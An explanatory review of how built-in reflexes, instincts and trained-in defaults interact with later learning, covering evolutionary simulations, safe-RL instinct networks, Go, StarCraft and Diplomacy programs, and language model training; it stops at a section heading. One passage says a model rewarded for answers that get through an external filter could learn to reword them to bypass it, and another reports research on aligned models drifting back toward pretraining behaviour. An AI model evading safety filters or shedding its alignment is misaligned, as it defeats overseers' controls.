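According to *Learning and evolution*, a review of simulations that combine the two processes, an animal's senses carry only very indirect information about its chances of leaving offspring, but evolution may be able to turn that information into a reward signal that the animal generates for itself. The review cites an experiment that David Ackley and Michael Littman published in 1991.

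The simulated creatures lived in a world with plants to eat and predators to avoid. Each creature inherited two neural networks. The evaluation network used what the creature sensed to rate its situation with a single number. This network stayed the same throughout the creature's life, so it served as a fixed reward. The action network chose the creature's movements, and the genes set only its starting values. Learning made a movement more likely in similar situations if the evaluation rose afterward, and less likely if it fell.

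Only selection connected a creature's inborn evaluation network to its survival, so a creature could be born with a network that rated predators highly. It would then learn to approach predators and get eaten.

To find out what selection was preserving, Ackley and Littman compared how fast different groups of genes changed. Most mutations in a gene that matters are harmful and die out with their carriers, so such genes change slowly. Early in a long run, selection preserved the genes for evaluating food, while the genes for acting on food varied more. Creatures still had to learn to approach plants, which they could do only if they evaluated plants as good. Later, creatures were born approaching plants, so selection preserved the action genes and the evaluation genes began to drift.

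The experiment supports the order that Hinton and Nowlan suggested, but it also shows that selection may stop maintaining a fixed reward once the action it teaches has become inborn. This could eventually undermine the inborn action. If the evaluation drifted so far that plants counted as bad, learning would start to train the creature not to approach them. Such drift can persist only while learning is too slow or too weak to do much harm within a lifetime.

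Evolution has to do this indirectly because animals cannot write what they learn into their genes. Hinton and Nowlan explain that this would require working backwards from a learned skill to the genetic changes that would produce it, which is generally very hard. Programs don't have this problem when the same code serves as both gene and body. *Out of Control* describes another experiment, in which Ackley and Littman let about a million small programs pass on improvements acquired during their lives. On complicated problems, this found solutions almost twice as good as when offspring inherited only the original code. A builder of learning machines can likewise copy what one machine has learned into the starting values of the next, where it becomes a default like any other.

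### Situations that teach nothing

Evolution might also set behaviour in situations where learning gets no feedback. Hallawa, Born and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Evo-RL* with agents whose inborn behaviour is a set of rules of the form "in this situation, do that". Where an agent's rules specify an action, the agent carries it out and learns nothing about that situation. In all other situations, it learns from reward. Evolution determines which situations the rules cover.

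One of the tasks was to balance a pole on a moving cart. The researchers divided the possible situations into small regions and made a certain share of them "rewardless", meaning that an agent got no feedback there while learning. The table gives the final scores for Q-learning alone and for Q-learning with evolved rules. The maximum score is 200, and 195 counts as solving the task.

| Rewardless situations | Q-learning alone | Q-learning with evolved rules |
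|---|---|---|
| 0% | 195 | 196 |
| 10% | 118 | 196 |
| 30% | 64 | 196 |
| 50% | 42 | 192 |

As the share of situations without reward grew, agents relied more on their inborn rules. This makes sense because selection was based on an agent's overall performance after learning, so it could favour a good response even where the agent had no way of learning that it was good. When every situation gave feedback, inborn rules were a waste of time. Q-learning alone solved the task after 910 practice episodes, while the combined method needed 10,800.

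The comparison probably exaggerates the value of instinct, because offspring also inherited a mixture of what their parents had learned. But Q-learning without evolution trained for the same total of 60,000 episodes and still did badly when feedback was patchy.

None of these agents could override an evolved rule. Hallawa and colleagues designed theirs that way, and Hinton and Nowlan did the same by using fixed connections. Both simulations show when an unchangeable behaviour is worth having, but they cannot show whether an inborn behaviour would persist if learning could change it.

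### Wiring that saves time

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador makes a similar argument about real animals in Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *Why AI needs a genome*. He says that most animals do well with little time spent learning because their genes have already wired in most of what they do. Flies dodge a swatter and bees pollinate flowers without being taught. Learning would take more time and resources. One AI system learned to recognise objects from 10 million labelled pictures. A child who asked what an object was every second, day and night, would need almost four months to get that many answers.

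A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, each connected to about a thousand others, and the genome is far too short to list every connection. Zador thinks it contains compressed rules for wiring the brain, which keep only what the most useful behaviours need. Nikhil Bhattasali, a student in Zador's laboratory, tested this idea on a simulated worm. Its controller, which had about two dozen neurons, copied part of the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*. The worm learned to swim much sooner with this wiring than without it.

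Zador's argument explains why an animal should be born with much of its structure, but not why that structure should resist change. The worm's wiring was a starting point for learning, and so are the language circuits that Zador says people are born with. The argument has held up less well as a forecast about AI, because models without anything like a genome have far surpassed GPT-3, the article's example.

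### Avoidance as the bottom layer

Safety is a more urgent reason than speed to build in a reflex, because a machine's mistakes may destroy it or kill people nearby. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argues that a kitchen robot needs built-in prohibitions because it cannot practically learn by trial and error that killing is wrong. Glukhov also warns that if the constraints are too tight, they will determine nearly everything the robot does, and what it has learned will hardly matter.

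In 1986 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed one of the best-known ways of building in reflexes, in which an engineer builds a robot's controller in layers, beginning with a simple one that works by itself. In *W-learning*, Humphrys gives the example of a first layer that avoids all things and a second that looks for food. Avoidance is the default because it takes control whenever the second layer is idle, and the robot will still avoid obstacles if an engineer removes the second layer.

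The avoidance layer is a separate controller, so changes in the upper layer cannot erase it. The upper layer can still suppress it, and the engineer decides in advance when that happens. The hard part is setting these priorities correctly for every situation the robot may meet.

Humphrys let the robot learn the priorities instead. A simulated robot had to carry food to a nest while avoiding a predator. It contained three Q-learners, each with its own fixed reward: one for picking up food, one for reaching the nest and one for shaking off the predator. Each also learned a weight W for every situation, which measured how much it lost when the robot followed another learner's choice:

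W ← (1 − α) · W + α · (P − A)

P is the reward the learner predicted it would get if it were in control, and A is its estimate after seeing what happened. The learner with the highest weight, W, gets control. If the predator-avoider predicts 0.5 from moving away, then estimates 0.1 because the robot went for food, its W in that situation moves towards the difference, 0.4.

Humphrys tried 125 combinations of rewards. The best robot collected 7.2 pieces of food per 100 steps and met a predator about once in 2,000 steps. Its reward for shaking off a predator was 0.5. When this reward was raised to 0.9 and the other two stayed the same, the robot met no predators but collected only 0.34 pieces of food per 100 steps. Some other combinations with a reward of 0.9 did better, so this reward alone did not determine the result. Still, a designer who lets a robot learn its priorities has to choose the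 sizes of the fixed rewards, which can affect its behaviour as much as setting the priorities directly.

### An instinct network that never learns

Grbic and Risi (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, used evolution to produce both the reflex and its priority. Their agent moves around a flat square with four dangerous zones. It has to find one of four goals that it cannot sense, so it must learn from reward which way to go. At each step it loses points according to its distance from the goal, and 10 more if it is in a dangerous zone.

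The agent has two neural networks, which combine at every step. The policy network learns during the agent's life and explores by adding random noise to the agent's movements. The instinct network stays frozen.

1. Both networks receive the agent's position and its distance from nearby dangers.
2. The policy network proposes a movement p.
3. The instinct network produces its own movement q and a number s between 0 and 1.
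4. The agent multiplies the policy's movement by s and the instinct's movement by 1 − s, and adds the results.

final movement = s · p + (1 − s) · q

Each of the two directions of movement has its own s, which ranges from 0, where the instinct has full control, to 1, where the policy does. Suppose the agent is just to the left of a dangerous zone and the policy proposes moving 0.08 to the right. If s is 0.25 and the instinct's own movement is 0.04 to the left, the agent moves 0.25 × 0.08 − 0.75 × 0.04 = −0.01, a small step away from danger. Learning cannot easily overcome this, because even if the policy proposed the largest permitted movement, 0.1, the agent would still move slightly to the left. The policy can, however, learn a route that needs less correction from the instinct.

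A genetic algorithm evolved the instinct together with the policy's starting values. In each generation, every agent learned to reach all four goals in turn, and the best 10% became parents. They passed on their instincts and starting values, but not what their policies had learned. Grbic and Risi then gave the agents a goal to learn and counted how often they entered a dangerous zone while exploring. The table shows averages over 20 repetitions. Distance scores closer to zero are better.

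| Agent | Entries into danger | Distance score |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved policy and instinct | 0.05 | −3.9 |
| Evolved policy that never had an instinct | 0.03 | −11.3 |
| Random starting policy, no instinct | 75.9 | −13.3 |
| Evolved policy with its instinct switched off | 8.6 | −8.2 |
| Evolved instinct with a random policy | 33.4 | −13.7 |

Compared with an untrained learner, both the agent with an instinct and the agent that evolved without one avoided practically every dangerous event. The latter's only protection was a good set of starting values. The instinct did help agents reach the goal, which those without it often failed to do. This fits the idea that an agent with a reliable reflex can explore more boldly, although results without the instinct varied widely.

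The last two rows show that the evolved networks depended on each other. The instinct prevented only a little over half of the dangerous entries when the policy was random, and the policy had not learned to stay safe without the instinct. In a version of the task with no dangers, agents with an instinct took longer to evolve, probably because evolution had to adjust two networks.

### Moving an instinct to a new task

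Evolving an instinct in this way takes a great deal of computation. In *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks* (2021), the same researchers trained one by ordinary reinforcement learning and then moved it to new tasks. The agent was a simulated robot in Safety Gym, a set of test environments from the company OpenAI. First the robot learned to reach a goal with no dangerous zones around. The researchers then froze this policy, added the zones and trained an instinct to work alongside it. The instinct's reward at each step was

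(1 − 100 · h) · m · r · 15

Here h is 1 if the robot is in a dangerous zone and 0 otherwise, r is its progress towards the goal, and m is the policy's share of control. If the robot safely moves 0.01 closer to the goal, the instinct's reward is 0.15 when the policy has full control and only 0.03 when the policy has a fifth of it. This difference trains the instinct not to interfere unnecessarily. For the same movement inside a dangerous zone, the reward is −14.85 when the policy has full control.

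The formula shows how hard it is to write a fixed reward without mistakes. If the robot moves away from the goal inside a dangerous zone, two factors are negative, so the instinct earns a positive reward. The instinct still learned to avoid the zones, perhaps because the frozen policy kept heading for the goal.

Finally, Grbic and Risi froze the instinct, combined it with a new random policy and trained the policy on a different task. In one task, the robot had to press the right button out of four. Over about 64,500 training episodes of 1,000 steps each, the median total number of collisions with dangerous zones was 608, or about one per 100 episodes. In OpenAI's tests of a similar task, ordinary learners had about 200 collisions per episode, and learners with safety constraints about 25. This comparison is rough because the tasks differed in several details. In Grbic and Risi's own experiment,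 learners without an instinct also collided far more often, even when they had practised on the first task.

The robot with an instinct was safer, but it moved more cautiously and scored slightly lower at pressing buttons. It may sometimes have been unable to move because dangerous zones blocked its path to the right button. The reflex remains active in that situation, so the robot could not take the direct route however much its policy learned. In a second task, pushing a box to a goal, its median score was similar to that of the other learners.

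The method also moves some of the danger into the instinct's own training, where it learned by colliding with many zones. Those collisions are acceptable in a simulator but not on a real road. The instinct can protect the robot only against hazards that look the same to its sensors as those in training.

### Acting before the reflex

The policy in these experiments can keep relying on its instinct. In the 2000s, Bernd Porr and Florentin Wörgötter developed learning rules that instead let a robot learn from its reflex how to do without it. Their robots had a touch sensor permanently connected to the motors, so that they turned away when they bumped into something. They also had a long-range sensor that detected obstacles earlier but at first had no effect on steering.

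In a later version of the method, the strength w of the connection from the long-range sensor to the motors changes according to

change in w = μ · u₁ · (change in u₀)

Here u₁ is a signal from the long-range sensor that persists briefly, u₀ is the signal from the touch sensor, and μ sets the speed of learning. When the robot approaches a wall, u₁ rises first. When it hits the wall, u₀ jumps and w increases. On the next approach, the long-range signal turns the robot a little earlier. After enough bumps, it turns before it touches the wall. The touch signal then stays at zero, so w stops changing.

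By then the robot has bypassed its reflex, but if an obstacle appears too suddenly for the long-range sensor, the robot bumps into it, turns away by reflex and starts learning again. Hershberger's best chick also avoided the sight that triggered its approach, but it did so to get food it would have lost by approaching, whereas the robot's learned turn serves the same purpose as its reflex.

This difference matters for the robot whose charger hangs on a wall. A robot that learns by Porr and Wörgötter's rule would start to turn away at an even greater distance from the wall, and its battery would stay empty. The rule contains no reward for charging, so the robot cannot learn that the reflex is a mistake. The rule shows that learning can make a reflex unnecessary, but not that learning will override a harmful reflex.

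### Reflexes that got in the way

In October 2026, Montes-Gonzalez simulated two food-seeking robots whose reflexes were harmful. The robots, e-pucks about 7 cm across, had a minute to find a circular feeding zone in an arena one metre square. Each could detect the food only while on top of it. Each could send its partner an on-off signal that revealed only the sender's location. The score was the share of the minute that each robot spent over the food, averaged across the two.

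The networks evolved in populations of 48, and Montes-Gonzalez then tested the best one from each run on 100 new episodes.

| Controller | Runs | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 3 | 0.588, 0.574, 0.600 |
| Network with exploration and avoidance reflexes, priorities set by hand | 1 | 0.257 |
| The same, plus a reflex that stops the robot over food | 1 | 0.336 |
| Network with exploration and avoidance reflexes, evolved priorities | 3 | 0.362, 0.356, 0.369 |
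| Network alone, with a compass pointing to the food | 1 | 0.928 |

Both robots were over the food together only 4.9% of the time with the hand-set priorities, compared with between 44% and 49% for the networks alone. The avoidance reflex became active in 12% of the steps that a robot spent over food with its partner nearby, and never when the partner was far away. But avoidance immediately preceded only 5 of the 46 times a robot left the food, so Montes-Gonzalez mainly blamed the interruptions to the network's search.

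The selector gives each channel a priority by adding up weighted signals, such as the presence of an obstacle or the robot's hunger. When the priorities could evolve, the weight behind avoidance and at least one other weight each moved in the same direction in all three runs.

| Weight | Set by hand | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of an obstacle on avoidance | 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
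| Effect of an obstacle on the network | −0.3 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.09 |
| Effect of hunger on exploration | 0.6 | 0.48 | −0.19 | 0.13 |

Obstacles also suppressed the network less, and in the third run they slightly raised its priority. Hunger did less to trigger random exploration, and in the second run hunger discouraged it. The network was in control 38% to 69% of the time, depending on the run. Even so, the robots spent about 13.5 fewer seconds per minute over the food than robots without reflexes. Evolution had started from weights close to the hand-set ones, and 150 generations may have been too few to move far from them.

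Selection also removed a behaviour that had merely become useless. Robots with a compass had nothing to learn from each other's signals, and they had stopped signalling by generation 90. Without a compass, one of the three network-only runs evolved a signal that meant "I am on the food". In another, the robots signalled almost all the time, pausing occasionally while on the food, and in the third they never signalled. All three runs scored about the same in the small arena.

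The evidence that reflexes also made the robots less adaptable is weaker. In an arena 1.5 metres square, robots with reflexes lost between 23% and 45% of their score, while the three networks without reflexes lost 5%, 23% and 36%. These ranges overlap, and the robots with the most informative signal lost the least.

The reflexes probably did worse here than Grbic and Risi's instincts because they were developed differently. Grbic and Risi's first instinct evolved together with the policy it protected, and their second lost reward whenever it interfered needlessly. Montes-Gonzalez wrote the e-pucks' reflexes by hand for a robot working alone, then gave them to robots that had to share a small space. The task also contained little danger for the reflexes to prevent. Collisions had no direct penalty, so avoiding them could raise the score only by leaving more time for feeding.

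The study ran each condition only one to three times, which is enough to show large differences but not how often each outcome would occur. The networks evolved and did not learn during their lifetimes, so the study also doesn't show whether a robot that learned from its own reward would weaken a disadvantageous reflex in the same way. Montes-Gonzalez suggests a design that would avoid the conflict, in which the selector chooses among several learned proposals, with no fixed reflexes as options.

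## Game programs that start from human play

Programs that learn to play games are the clearest machine test of a default held in starting values. Developers have trained some of them to imitate people before they learned from winning and losing, and have started others from random play. In the first group, the network copied its default from records of human games, so nobody hard-coded it. Welch's claim still applies, because learning can change copied starting values as easily as hand-set ones. But a habit copied from experts is usually much better than a rule like reversing at every wall, so learning is less likely to remove it.

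### Learning Go with and without people

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how AlphaGo learned. A policy network, which gives each possible move a probability, first learned to predict the moves of human experts. Reinforcement learning then improved it. A second network learned from self-play games to predict the winner from a given position.

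The program also looked ahead by simulating sequences of moves. At each point in a simulation, it tried the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move, P is the policy network's probability for it, and n is the number of times the search has tried it. N is the total number of tries for all moves in that position, and c is a constant. A move that people rarely play has a low P, so the search rarely tries it at first. Suppose there are only two moves, the network gives one 99% and the other 1%, and the search rates them as equally good. The search will first try the second move after about 100 simulations. If the network instead gives the second move a probability of 1 in 2,000, that takes about 2,000 simulations.

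In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which used a similar search but started with random numbers in its network and was given only the rules. In training, it ran 1,600 simulations for each move. These might never reach an unlikely move, so the programmers mixed random noise into the probabilities at the start of each search. The search usually found better moves than the network proposed. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices and to predict the winner, which made the next search stronger. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

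That score is weak evidence about the effect of starting from human play, because the two programs also had different networks. Silver and colleagues tested two of the changes separately, and each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, a rating system in which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games and a 600-point lead means winning about 97%. The better network design alone could therefore have produced a very one-sided match.

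DeepMind also trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's only to imitate human players. It chose the same move as a professional in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. Because the two networks shared a design, this is a fairer comparison of self-play with imitation. But the imitation network was not then trained on its own games, so the experiment can't show whether self-play would have removed the habits it learned from people.

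If a program that started from human games still plays like people, that alone does not show that a default has survived, because both may simply have found good moves. AlphaGo Zero was trained without human games, yet its moves matched those of professionals about half the time. A larger version trained for 40 days matched them slightly more often, at 51.3%.

AlphaGo Zero also found several *joseki*, the standard sequences that human players use in the corners of the board. After 10 hours it favoured a weak corner move, which it later gave up. After 47 hours its most frequent corner sequence was one that professionals also play, in which a player invades the corner at the point on the third line from each edge. It later preferred a new variation. It learned ladders, a way of chasing stones across the board, later in its training than human beginners do in theirs. Learning can evidently replace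 a human-like habit when the program finds something it rates more highly, but the program had learned this habit too, so it was not a default.

### The match against AlphaGo Master

A better test is AlphaGo Master, which had the same network architecture, learning algorithm and search method as AlphaGo Zero but began with human data. In January 2017 it won all 60 online games it played against leading professionals. AlphaGo Zero then beat it by 89 games to 11. One would expect this sort of result if starting from human data had left Master with habits that further learning could not remove.

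Master's loss to AlphaGo Zero has other possible explanations. Master still used board features that engineers had designed by hand, and it estimated who was winning partly from rollouts, fast simulated games played to the end. The version of AlphaGo Zero that beat it had 40 blocks of layers in its network, twice as many as the version that beat AlphaGo Lee, and had trained for 40 days on 29 million games. Silver and colleagues do not give Master's number of blocks or training time, so a difference in either could be the cause. The margin also depended on when DeepMind stopped training AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said the team never found the limit of the program's ability because it needed the computers for something else.

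Master's connection to human play was also less direct than it sounds. In May 2017, Andy Okun reported from a conference in China that David Silver had said Master's networks trained entirely on games that earlier versions played against themselves. The later paper describes Master's training as starting from human data. Both accounts may be true if the human influence came through those earlier versions, which had learned from people. In that case, any human habit in Master had already survived at least one round of self-play.

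The games themselves are only weak evidence. In the American Go E-Journal's *Master/AlphaGo Commentaries* (2017), the professional Michael Redmond found a similar "taste" in how Master and AlphaGo Zero played, especially in how they handled corner invasions. He thought Master started fights sooner, while Zero had a strong bias for territory. But the 20 published games between them used essentially two openings, with identical moves for about the first 20 turns, so they provide much less evidence about the programs' habits than 20 independent games would.

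In the forum thread *AlphaGo Zero*, Uberdude, a strong British amateur, noted that the same corner sequence appeared in eight of those games. AlphaGo Zero took the same side of it every time and won seven. Both programs presumably rated the sequence as acceptable for their own side, and the results suggest that Master's rating was wrong. If so, Master did not copy the mistake directly from professionals, because a database of their games contained no example of the sequence.

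Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, argued that the new method was more powerful because human knowledge no longer limited it. The match against Master is consistent with that view but does not establish it. A proper test would train the same network several times from each starting point, with the same features and training time, and then look for differences that persist. Outsiders could not simply rerun DeepMind's program to do this. In a 2017 online question session, Silver said AlphaGo had retired and its code was too intricate to release.

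### AlphaStar's penalty for leaving human play

Silver also said in that session that AlphaGo Zero could learn steadily from random play because its search found much better moves than the network did alone, which gave each round of training better play to copy. This works in Go because both players see the whole board and the program can simulate the consequences of any move exactly.

The video game StarCraft II is much harder to learn by trial and error. Players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, without seeing most of what the opponent is doing. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), had about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step and no search to guide it. A program that has learned to fight with ground units will probably use aircraft badly if it tries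 them, and lose more often. To discover that aircraft can be better, it would have to carry out a precise series of actions over thousands of steps, which random exploration is very unlikely to produce.

AlphaStar began by imitating people, using 971,000 recorded games from the top 22% of players. It then learned by playing against a large and changing group of versions of itself. Throughout this training, a KL penalty discouraged it from diverging from the network that imitated people. In some games it also received extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human game, such as the order in which a player built the first 20 buildings and units.

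The researchers compared these uses of human data in a smaller experiment, limited to one map and one of the game's three factions. On the experiment's rating scale, a program that does nothing scores 0 and the game's easiest built-in opponent scores 418.

| Human data used | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation, with no further learning | 936 |
| Human starting values, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
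| The same, plus the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, plus human strategy information | 1,540 |

Without human data, the program learned so little that it was weaker than the easiest built-in opponent. These experiments stopped after 10 billion steps, and a much longer run might have narrowed the gap. More surprisingly, reinforcement learning from human starting values raised the rating only 84 points above imitation alone, while adding the penalty raised it by another 380.

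The KL penalty improved the policy that AlphaStar found, although in theory such a penalty can only reduce the reward that the best possible policy earns. AlphaStar was far from finding that best policy. Vinyals and colleagues explain that the penalty kept the program exploring a wide variety of human strategies. Without it, the program could abandon a strategy after playing it badly and never practise it enough to discover its value. The program learned less successfully when it was free to leave the default, because the default contained information that the program could not easily recover by exploration.

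AlphaStar's training system also kept a frozen copy of the default, the original human-trained network. The training partners included *exploiters*, programs that searched for weaknesses in the main players or in the whole group. From time to time, the system reset some exploiters to the frozen copy to start a new search. This could restore human strategies that an exploiter had lost through learning.

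The penalty did not confine AlphaStar to ordinary human ability. The version that only imitated people was better than 84% of ranked players, while the final version was better than 99.8%. AlphaStar could also select units more flexibly than people can, choosing any set of its units anywhere on the map, but it did not seem to take advantage of this, which Vinyals and colleagues attribute to the human data. If they are right, the program kept a human default that deprived it of an advantage. They did not test this by removing the human data and checking whether the missing behaviour appeared.

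### Partners who expect human conventions

AlphaStar needed human data mainly to explore. In the board game Diplomacy, there is a different reason to stay close to human play, which is that a player usually can't get far without help from a neighbour. Seven players compete to control a majority of the 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and all reveal their moves at once. In the "no-press" version the players cannot talk, so they can signal their intentions only through their moves.

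In *No Press Diplomacy* (2019), Paquette, Lu and colleagues trained a program called DipNet to imitate more than 150,000 human games, then trained it further by self-play. Both the imitator and the self-play version beat the popular rule-based programs of the time. A later program, DORA, learned without human data and became superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy. But *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) reports that DORA played the full game poorly when the other players were not copies of itself.

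A simpler game shows how this can happen. Two players each choose A or B without talking. They get 1 point each if both choose A, 2 points each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Suppose people always choose A. A program that starts by choosing at random and plays with copies of itself will at first have a partner that chooses each option half the time. Choosing A earns it 0.5 points on average and choosing B earns it 1, so it learns to choose B. It will then get 2 points with its copies and nothing with people.

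If the program starts from near-human play, choosing A 99% of the time, its copy does the same. A earns 0.99 on average and B only 0.02. However often the program tries B, it will not become the better choice unless the copy chooses B more than a third of the time. So the human default can survive even with plenty of exploration and no penalty, because the value of leaving it depends on whether the copy leaves it too.

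Go does not have this problem. One player's gain is the other's loss, so perfect play guarantees a certain result or better, whatever the opponent does. A human habit is therefore worth keeping only if it produces good moves, and a bad habit that learning fails to remove is a handicap. In Diplomacy, a mediocre convention can work better than a cleverer one because the other players expect and understand it.

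This is why the 2022 program used a penalty to stay close to a policy that imitated people. Its training games were mostly a poor substitute for games with humans, and the penalty added information about how humans would respond. Earlier work on no-press Diplomacy had combined such a penalty with a method for finding stable strategies. The resulting program predicted human moves at least as accurately as imitation did and played substantially better. Staying close to human play can therefore improve results even when the designer cares only about winning, as long as winning depends on cooperation.

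Other researchers have tried to build programs that cooperate well with people without using human data. If they succeed, it will mean that compatibility with human conventions matters most, and that copying human games is only one way to achieve it.

The same disagreement has continued beyond games. In a talk titled *The Era of Experience*, Silver (2025) predicted an "inevitable transition" from human data to learning from experience. He gave three examples: AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also mastered chess and the Japanese game shogi; AlphaProof, which won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad; and DiscoRL, which discovered learning algorithms better than any that people had designed. AlphaZero and AlphaProof worked in fields where a program can check success by exact rules, so they are weaker evidence about tasks like Diplomacy, where success depends on what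 other people expect. Google DeepMind's *Is Human Data Enough* (2025), a podcast episode with Silver, contrasts AlphaZero with large language models, which depend on human data and feedback.

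## Language models: which trained-in behaviour survives more training

AlphaStar first imitated people and then learned from winning and losing. Developers train the large language models behind chatbots in a similar order, but with far more imitation. A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. These probabilities are its policy. The model writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

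Training has three main stages. In *pretraining*, a network that starts with random numbers learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. Developers call the result a *base model*. It continues a text in whatever way the collection makes likely, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. In the second stage, *fine-tuning on examples*, the network trains in the same way on a much smaller set of good answers. In the third stage, people, other models or a checking program score the model's own answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

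In this section, "default" means whatever the model did before a given stage of training. Strictly speaking, the default is the behaviour of the random network, but that definition is less useful because the behaviour is gibberish and training erases it. For fine-tuning on examples, the default is the base model's behaviour, which was learned from text and not set by hand. For reinforcement learning, it also includes the behaviour that the model learned from those examples.

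### Rules that only sound hard-coded

Some developers publish rules for their models in language that suggests a fixed program. In January 2026 Anthropic released a constitution for its model Claude that contains "hard constraints". Fortune (2026) gives the example of never providing meaningful assistance with bioweapons attacks. This constraint is not a line of code, nor is it held in a separate circuit like the wall robot's rule.

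Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that *Claude's Constitution* "plays a crucial role in our training process". According to Fortune, the model uses the principles during training to criticise and revise its own responses. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic also uses the document to produce artificial training text and to rank responses. The constraint therefore ends up in the network's weights along with everything else the model has learned, and later training can change those weights. "Hard" presumably describes the rule's content, which allows no exceptions, and not how the model stores it.

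A filter can run outside the model, as a separate program that checks requests or answers and blocks some of them. Training the model doesn't alter the filter, just as training a robot's policy didn't alter the frozen instinct network in Grbic and Risi's experiments. But if training rewarded answers that get through, the model could learn to bypass it by rewording answers that the filter would otherwise block.

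### Drift back toward pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that fine-tuned models tend to return to the behaviour they acquired in pretraining. They call this tendency *elasticity* and test it in two ways.

First, the researchers fine-tuned three base models (Llama 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion weights, and Llama 3 with 8 billion) on examples, and saved three successive versions of each. They then trained earlier versions on text that later versions had written, and later versions on text from earlier ones. The training loss, which falls as a model predicts the text better, was lower when later versions trained on earlier versions' text in all 27 comparisons. For the smaller Llama 2 and a general set of instructions, the loss was 0.167 when the last version trained on the first version's text and 0.235 when the first trained on the last's.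 In other cases the difference was tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The loss also depends on how predictable the text is, so it may have been lower simply because the earlier versions wrote more predictable text.

The second test used film reviews. Ji and colleagues trained the smaller Llama 2 and the 2-billion-weight Gemma to write positive reviews, using 1,000 to 10,000 examples. Then they trained the models on up to 2,000 negative reviews. Models trained on more positive examples were more positive at first, but they lost that positivity faster and ended up more negative. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

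Ji and colleagues interpret the steep part as a return to pretraining and the flat part as resistance to moving away from it. They may be right, but the negative reviews directly trained the models to be more negative, and a score that has already fallen a long way has less room to fall. Further training on unrelated text would have better tested whether models drift back by themselves.

Ji and colleagues base their explanation on the amount of text. They prove that if the pretraining text is k times as large as the fine-tuning text, adding a little new text worsens the model's fit to the fine-tuning text roughly k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining text. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. With k = 1,000, a change that barely affects what the model learned in pretraining could seriously damage what it learned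 in fine-tuning. However, the theorem assumes a particular statistical distribution of the text and treats the model as fitting all the texts together, so it doesn't account for the order of training. The researchers say that cost kept them from testing elasticity over the whole course of pretraining and alignment.

### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Reinforcement learning has made language models much better at mathematics and programming, where a program can check each answer. It may have taught them something new, or it may have made them choose more often what they could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate these possibilities by giving models many tries at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on one try, its chance of solving it at least once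 in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At p = 1%, a single try nearly always fails, but 256 tries have a 92% chance of at least one success. Many tries therefore reveal abilities the default policy rarely uses. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion weights, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Solved on one try | Solved within 256 tries |
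|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model was nearly three times as accurate as the base model on a single try, but it solved about 43 fewer problems with many tries. In a separate comparison on 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 with repeated tries. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

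Lucky guesses explain little of this. Yue and colleagues read each model's working for the 25 hardest problems it solved in a set of school mathematics. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. The KL penalty, which pulls a model toward its default, does not explain it either, because the 450-step experiment left it out. Adding a weak KL penalty left accuracy on one try about the same but made accuracy over 128 tries much lower.

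Other experiments had similar results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 problems that a small model got right only after reinforcement learning and found that the base model solved every one within 64 tries. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) compared a 14-billion-weight model before and after reinforcement learning. The training raised its accuracy on one try from 37.7% to 54.6%, left its accuracy over 64 tries at 77.4%, and made the first calculation in its answers much less varied. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) used a better method of picking answers from the base model and nearly matched reinforcement learning without any training.

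*Select and Improve* (2026) controlled what models knew before reinforcement learning. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples of only forward reasoning, only backward reasoning, or a mixture of the two, and then trained them all by reinforcement learning on harder problems. Models that had seen only one kind of reasoning improved on the problems that suited it and hardly at all on the others. The model trained on the mixture already had both strategies, and during reinforcement learning it learned which to use for which problem.

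Yue and colleagues contrast this with AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and kept improving. A language model has so many possible answers that random exploration would almost never find a correct one, so it needs its default behaviour to get any reward. But the default also determines which answers it tries. Training on examples from a stronger model does not have this limit, and Yue and colleagues found that a model trained this way solved more problems than its base model at every number of tries.

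### What longer training can add

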